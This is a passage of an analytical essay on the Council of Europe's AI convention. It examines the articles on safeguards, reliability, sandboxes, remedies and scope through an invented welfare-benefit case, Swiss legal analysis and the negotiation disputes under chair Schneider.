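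Schneider explained his own view of privacy with an example from Switzerland, in the earlier session that EuroDIG transcribed. He said Swiss voters had nearly rejected biometric passports (in a 2009 vote), even though the United States and others had warned that travel would be much more complicated without them. According to Schneider, most objectors did not mind biometric data in the passport itself. They disliked the plan to store everyone's data in a central database and felt that decentralised storage would be safer, because it would be harder to give others access, intentionally or not.

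Schneider concluded that "it's less about the what, sometimes it's about the how" and the safeguards. People like getting through an airport gate quickly, but they do not trust a system if they do not know who can access their data.

The example fits the second part of Article 11, on safeguards. It also raises a difficulty for Schneider's summary of the convention, in which the "what" is clear and governments have options in the "how". In the passport vote, people cared most about the "how", but Article 11 would let a government choose either a central database or decentralised storage, provided its safeguards were effective and met its existing legal obligations.

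### Reliability

Article 12 deals with the reliability of AI systems. For example, police might buy face-matching software that meets a technical standard when tested on clear photographs but makes many more mistakes with blurred images from street cameras. The article is one of the weakest of the seven principles because it requires governments only to "promote" reliability, through measures that "could include" requirements on quality and security.

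Stoyanova points out that the article uses the verb "promote", not "ensure", but she later treats it as an obligation to ensure adequate quality and security. That obligation would give people a way to challenge the assumption that a certified system is sound. This reading is hard to defend because the words "could include" let governments decide whether to set quality requirements.

The commentary relies heavily on technical standards and certification. Critics object that private or unrepresentative bodies often write the standards, as Stoyanova notes. The commentary partly addresses this concern by saying that standards may not be enough, and that governments may also need to provide reliable information on whether developers follow them in practice. In the police example, this information would help only if it covered the conditions in which officers use the software.

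On his slides, Schneider calls this principle "Reliability and trust", but the article's title is just "Reliability", and he does not explain the addition. The article does cover trust in the outputs of AI systems, and the commentary specifies that this trust should be justified. The commentary also warns that people sometimes accept a machine's results without questioning them, so a campaign that made the police trust their software more without making it more accurate would do harm.

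### Safe innovation

Article 13 uses the weakest verb of the seven principles. It calls upon governments to enable controlled environments, often called regulatory sandboxes, where developers can test AI systems under official supervision. For example, a start-up could try a system for reading X-rays in two hospitals while the health regulator checked its errors. According to the commentary, testing early is useful because developers can deal with some risks effectively only at the design stage. The principle also applies to systems that are not yet on the market, because the treaty's exemption for research does not affect it.

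Innovation mattered to Schneider for diplomatic reasons too. He told Swissinfo that the rules should be "conducive to innovation", which meant including the countries with the largest AI industries. Otherwise, he said, Europe would remain a "closed club".

Schneider's disagreement with Hernández Ramos over innovation began with a question from the audience at the June session. The questioner had seen migrants in Italy wait in detention for about a year until a judge was free to consider their applications for refugee status. He said technology might shorten that wait, and refusing to use it could violate their rights more than a biased system would. He asked whether the convention really balanced innovation and regulation.

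Hernández Ramos called the conflict false and compared innovation that ignores human rights to driving cars into people to show how strong the metal is.

Schneider answered "as an economist" that competition makes the tension real. He said that in capitalist societies the stronger, more agile company gets rich and the slow one disappears. He accepted that Hernández Ramos was right from a legal point of view.

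Hernández Ramos described what the law permits, and Schneider described how companies behave under competition. Both can be right, but Schneider's point better explains why a government needs supervision and penalties as well as principles. The Italian case supports Hernández Ramos in one respect, because faster decisions could serve the detainees' rights.

A sandbox only partly relieves the tension. It gives a careful company more legal certainty and lets a regulator find problems early. But a company that expects to profit from moving fast can stay out, and Article 13 does not require governments to make anyone take part. Governments have to use the other principles to deal with such companies, above all accountability, which can make it expensive to go too far.

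### The principles as guides for judges

The EU will rely on its existing law to carry out the convention, so the principles' main effect there could come through the courts.

Stoyanova argues that the principles can guide the interpretation of existing human rights law. Rights such as privacy are too general to settle many questions about AI. When she wrote in 2025, the European Court of Human Rights had not ruled on harm caused by an AI system, and its closest cases concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition. Judges will have to decide what a government should have done to protect people, and a treaty specific to AI could help them. She suggests, for instance, that dignity and autonomy could in some contexts support a right not to be subject to AI-generated decisions.

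Data protection law offers a precedent. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit fraud. Stoyanova cites the judgment to show that principles such as transparency and data minimisation (collecting no more data than necessary) can help interpret the right to private life.

The wording of the AI convention supports her argument better for some principles than for others. Articles 8 and 9 are the most useful because they set aims without referring back to existing law. If a welfare office cut someone's benefits based on a score that nobody could explain, a court could treat Article 8 as evidence of what governments have agreed to provide. Articles 10 and 11 offer less guidance. Article 10 mainly restates that discrimination law applies, which gives little help to a judge who is unsure how to apply that law to an algorithm. Its paragraph on overcoming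 inequalities is more helpful, although it too refers back to existing obligations.

The treaty's drafts, which judges may consult as a secondary aid to interpretation, weaken her suggestion about Article 7. They show that the negotiators dropped an explicit right to refuse AI decisions, and a government could argue that a court should not restore it.

Governments could also object to the whole approach. According to the commentary, the convention is not meant to affect existing human rights obligations where they overlap with the principles. Article 21, which protects existing rights, also rules out reading the convention as "otherwise affecting" them. Similarly, the ITU quotes Schneider as saying that the drafters did not set out to create new human rights.

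These statements limit Stoyanova's argument but do not defeat it. A judge in Strasbourg interpreting the European Convention on Human Rights could use the AI principles as evidence of what its existing rights mean when a government uses AI. For example, Stoyanova suggests that the right to a fair trial could include a right to challenge evidence obtained with the help of an AI system. The transparency principle in Article 8 of the AI convention would strengthen that claim, because a defendant can hardly challenge evidence without knowing how the system produced it. A general right to refuse AI decisions would be much harder to derive unless judges could base it on a right that people already have.

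## Remedies and procedural safeguards, and whom they reach

On his Luxembourg slides of November 2024, Schneider summed up the convention's rules on challenging decisions based on AI in three points. Relevant information must be documented and made available. It should be sufficient for people to contest such a decision. They must also have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities.

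Schneider put these three points under the heading "Remedies and Procedural safeguards", but they all come from the second paragraph of Article 14, which covers remedies. He left out Article 15, which covers safeguards, and the conditions that limit most of the duties.

| Duty | On Schneider's slide? | Conditions in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations (Article 14.1) | No | Only as far as a Party's international obligations require remedies, and consistent with its legal system |
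| Documented information (14.2a) | Yes | Only for systems that could "significantly affect human rights"; affected people receive it "where appropriate and applicable" |
| Enough information to contest a decision (14.2b) | Yes | The system must have made the decision or "substantially informed" it |
| An effective way to complain (14.2c) | Yes | None in the clause itself |
| Procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights (15.1) | No | Only where a system "significantly impacts" human rights, and in accordance with existing law |
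| Notice that one is dealing with an AI system (15.2) | No | Governments "seek to ensure" it, "as appropriate for the context" |

According to the treaty's official commentary, each government decides which effects on human rights are significant and when a system has "substantially informed" a decision. Governments may also withhold information to protect public order, security or other important public interests. Schneider's version therefore makes the duties in Article 14 sound firmer than they are. It also understates what the chapter covers by leaving out Article 15.

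Schneider listed the demands on those who build and use AI as one of the challenges in the negotiations, but he did not say which demands were in dispute. The final text addresses only governments, which leaves these demands unsettled. It does not specify whether the developer of a system or the organisation using it must keep the records.

### A refused benefit

An invented case shows how the two articles would work. Marta applies to her town's welfare office for a housing benefit. The office's AI software compares applications with past cases and gives hers a fraud risk score of 87 out of 100. A caseworker sees the score, looks through Marta's bank statements, finds a transfer Marta cannot explain and refuses the benefit. The refusal letter does not mention the score. Marta's country has ratified the convention, which is in force.

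The government must first ensure that someone documents relevant information about the system and its use. The records might cover the data behind the score and the instructions to caseworkers. The commentary cites welfare benefits as one area where AI could lead to human rights violations, so the software would probably count as significant. Bodies with a right of access, such as a data protection authority, could then inspect the records.

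Marta's own access is less certain, because she does not know that the score exists. The notice in Article 15 is for people who interact with an AI system, such as a chatbot on the office's website, but she dealt with a caseworker. She would have to learn of the score through Article 14, under which she receives information only "where appropriate and applicable". A government could try to use those words to justify the office's silence. But it must also ensure that people have enough information to contest a decision, and Marta would need to know about the score to contest it.

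The office might reply that the caseworker refused the benefit because of the transfer, so the score did not "substantially inform" the decision. Marta could answer that nobody would have searched her bank statements without the score. The treaty leaves this dispute to national law. If she won, she might learn that the software had treated her three recent changes of address as a sign of fraud, and could explain that she had been moving between shelters. Where "relevant and appropriate", she could also challenge the use of the software, for example if no law allowed the office to score applicants.

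She could complain to whichever authority her country makes responsible, perhaps an appeals tribunal or the independent oversight body that Article 26 requires. According to the commentary, an effective remedy must be able to put the situation right directly, so an authority that could only publish a report on the software would not be enough. Public interest organisations may also need to be able to complain in some situations, according to the commentary, which would be useful if the software had misjudged hundreds of applicants.

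Article 15 requires the usual procedural guarantees to remain effective when an office uses AI. According to the commentary, these should include human oversight, such as having people with the necessary competence, training and authority review a decision before or after the office makes it. A caseworker who signed whatever the software suggested would not be providing that oversight.

Near the end of the talks, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights called for the treaty to explicitly safeguard a right to human review of automated decisions. The final text contains no such right. Marta could cite the commentary, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.

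### What Swiss law would need

*Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), by Switzerland's Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz), examines what ratifying the convention would require of Switzerland. It concludes that Article 14 does not require new kinds of remedy, but that Switzerland would need new legislation to make its existing remedies work for people affected by AI.

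The constitutional right to be heard, the freedom of information law and the Data Protection Act all give people some access to information, but the office considers them insufficient for Article 14. It also points out that the developers of AI systems, rather than the authorities using the systems, usually hold the relevant information. A register of AI systems would be one solution, although the treaty does not require it.

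A second gap would affect Marta directly. Under the Data Protection Act, people must be told when a machine alone has made a significant decision about them. They can then state their point of view and ask about the logic behind it. These rights do not apply when a person makes the decision with a machine's help. The Bundesamt für Justiz's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), a set of factsheets for a workshop on implementing the convention, gives the example of a score that feeds into a decision. Article 14 of the convention is broader because it covers decisions that an AI system has "substantially informed".

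Swiss law would also need a wider duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot on a public authority's website.

The Bundesamt für Justiz finds most of the guarantees in Article 15 already present in Swiss law. Authorities must give reasons for their decisions, and people can see their files. In Marta's case, the office would expect the file to include the system's input data and its result. The reasons would have to explain the logic of her particular case, not just describe the software in general. The office admits that this is especially difficult with machine learning, and that a claimant may be unable to draw any conclusions from the information she receives.

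It also notes that automated processing needs data in a standard format, so a form may accept only numbers in some fields. Marta could enter her three addresses but have nowhere to explain why she had moved.

The analysis covers federal and international law but not the laws of the cantons and municipalities, which run most social assistance in Switzerland, so it cannot fully settle what would happen in a case like Marta's. It still shows that a treaty that, as Schneider describes it, creates no new substantive rights can require a country with well-developed administrative law to change that law.

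### If an employer or a security service decides

Suppose Marta instead applies for a job at a supermarket chain, which rejects her because similar software predicts she will leave within a year. Her legal position now depends on a choice her government made under Article 3.

Each Party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. A company that processes benefit claims for a town would therefore come under the same rules as the town's welfare office. For other private actors, such as a supermarket, the Party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI, which include Articles 14 and 15, or by taking "other appropriate measures".

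If Marta's government has chosen the first option, she can expect rules on records, information and complaints much like those for the welfare office. Under the second, she may have to rely on weaker protection, since the commentary allows administrative and voluntary measures. The government can change its declaration at any time. In his slides, Schneider fairly describes the treaty as addressing risks from public and private actors "but in different ways and with a lot of flexibility".

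The Bundesamt für Justiz doubts that Switzerland could rely on voluntary or purely administrative measures, partly because imposing duties that affect companies' fundamental rights generally requires an act of parliament. It therefore assumes that Switzerland would apply Chapters II to VI to companies too, but only where fundamental rights have some effect between private parties. The Swiss constitution gives these rights direct effect between private parties only for equal pay for women and men. Otherwise they apply between them through laws such as the Gender Equality Act.

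A robot mower that cuts only half the lawn would normally be a warranty matter. Marta would have a stronger case if the software marked down women who had taken maternity leave than if it had only misjudged how long she would stay.

In a third version of the story, the intelligence service uses an AI system to vet applicants for jobs at an airport, and Marta fails. Under Article 3, a Party does not have to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", so she could not count on Articles 14 and 15 for records or an explanation.

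The exemption comes with the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights obligations, and democratic institutions. In a country bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, Marta could still use that treaty, but she couldn't rely on the AI convention's specific duties on information, and information is especially hard to obtain in this field.

The exemption depends on the purpose of an activity, whoever carries it out. A private contractor vetting applicants for the intelligence service could fall under it, while police officers investigating a burglary would not. The convention would still apply to a welfare office that used the same software as the intelligence service. National defence is outside the treaty altogether, because the Council of Europe has no competence for it.

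The convention does not define national security, and the Bundesamt für Justiz notes that states have never agreed on a definition. The Swiss government has used a broad definition that includes policing, criminal prosecution and natural disasters. The office reads the exemption more narrowly, as mainly covering the secret work of intelligence services. The commentary supports this reading by keeping regular law enforcement within the treaty, but only where national security is not at stake, which each government will initially decide for itself.

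### The dispute over companies

On his slides, Schneider listed private actors and national security among the challenges of the negotiation. In early 2024, before the committee adopted the text, Swissinfo called the convention's scope the main point of dispute.

More than 90 NGOs and academics signed an open letter asking governments to include both the public and private sectors. Karsten Donnay, a political scientist at the University of Zurich who signed it, said, "We either include everyone or no one." Tarek Naguib of the Swiss group Humanrights.ch feared that exempting companies would signal that human rights were open to compromise. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American think tank, argued that private companies pose the greatest threat in AI. Swissinfo added that companies could otherwise spread deepfakes and disinformation without consequences.

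That last point goes too far, since national laws would still apply to those companies. But the NGOs had a good reason to want equal rules. An employer, a bank or a landlord can use the same kind of scoring software as a welfare office, and a rejection from any of them can do as much harm.

American delegates proposed that the treaty set no binding rules for the private sector. In January 2024, American pressure groups had urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to resist such rules, which they said would endanger the country's lead in AI. The governments of Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position with the legal argument that conventions of this kind traditionally protect citizens from interference by the state, not from threats by private individuals.

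The argument fits the origins of human rights law better than its present state. The European Court of Human Rights also requires governments to protect people from one another in some situations. The Bundesamt für Justiz cites this case law and the UN treaties on racial discrimination, women's rights and disability as sources of obligations that could extend the AI convention's effect to relations between private parties. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights wanted the convention to require states to protect people from violations by both public and private actors.

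By early 2024, according to Swissinfo, the negotiators had two options before them:

- **Opt-out:** The convention would cover both sectors, but a state could temporarily exempt private companies, with a review after a few years. The EU and civil society groups supported this version.
- **Opt-in:** The convention would bind states only for the public sector. For companies, governments would "seek to ensure" that adequate measures were in place. American lobbyists strongly favoured this version, and the Swiss delegation supported it too.

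The choice of default mattered politically as well as legally. An unnamed insider told Swissinfo that an opt-out would force the United States to say openly that it was exempting its companies, which would make it look like the "bad boys". The insider believed this was why the United States wanted lower standards for everyone.

The final text lies between the two. Governments "shall address" the risks from private actors, which is firmer than seeking to ensure that measures exist. Every Party must also declare its approach and report on it to the others within two years, so none can leave companies out without the others knowing. But a Party that prefers "other appropriate measures" can keep them indefinitely. The commentary says only that the drafters expect such approaches "to develop over time".

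The NGOs considered this well short of equal rules. Opponents of binding rules did not get everything they wanted either, because a government that did nothing about private AI would break the treaty.

Switzerland's delegation supported the opt-in, but a few months later the Swiss justice ministry concluded that Swiss law would probably require the country to apply the convention's principles and duties to companies anyway.

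The Bundesamt für Justiz describes the national security exemption as a compromise between states that wanted to exclude the field entirely and states that wanted it fully included. The Swiss delegation was in the second group. The Commissioner for Human Rights had asked that any exemption be based on law, and necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The commentary applies a similar test to security activities that interfere with human rights, but the treaty text does not mention necessity or proportionality.

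### The charge against the chair

Some participants blamed Schneider for the direction of the talks. The news site Euractiv, quoted by Swissinfo, cited sources who said that he and the Council of Europe's secretariat had not been neutral and had pushed the arguments of the United States and other observer countries "while putting aside contradicting ones".

Schneider called the accusation unfair. "All sides accuse me of not giving their position enough attention," he told Swissinfo, pointing to his role as moderator. His supporters said he had a tough job and that seeking a global treaty was the right approach.

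Neither side offered much proof. Euractiv's sources were anonymous, and the passage Swissinfo quotes gives no example of an argument Schneider set aside. A neutral chair would expect complaints from all sides, but a chair who leaned slightly towards one side could hear them too.

Switzerland's support for the opt-in made the suspicion more plausible. However, a chair does not speak for his country's delegation, and the Swiss delegation wanted a stricter treaty on national security than the one adopted. The clause on bans that the chair and the secretariat proposed in 2023 was also stronger than the final version, which does not suggest that he was set on weakening the text.

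Euractiv also speculated about a national motive, suggesting that Switzerland might benefit from a diplomatic success because the former Swiss minister Alain Berset was a candidate for Secretary General of the Council of Europe, a post he later won. Schneider dismissed the idea, saying that he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years and that Berset probably would not recognise him.

Schneider's understanding of his mandate is a better explanation. His slides list a "global instrument, not just CoE member states" among the committee's tasks. Swissinfo objected that the terms of reference called for "a global view of the subject" and inclusive consultation, but not for as many countries as possible to sign. Schneider replied that the negotiating partners themselves wanted a treaty with worldwide appeal.

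A chair with that aim has to take particular care over objections from governments that might withdraw. The United States, Canada and Japan could withdraw more easily than the Council of Europe's own members, so they could gain influence even if Schneider did not share their views. This would have looked much like favouritism to an NGO that was not present when governments drafted the text.
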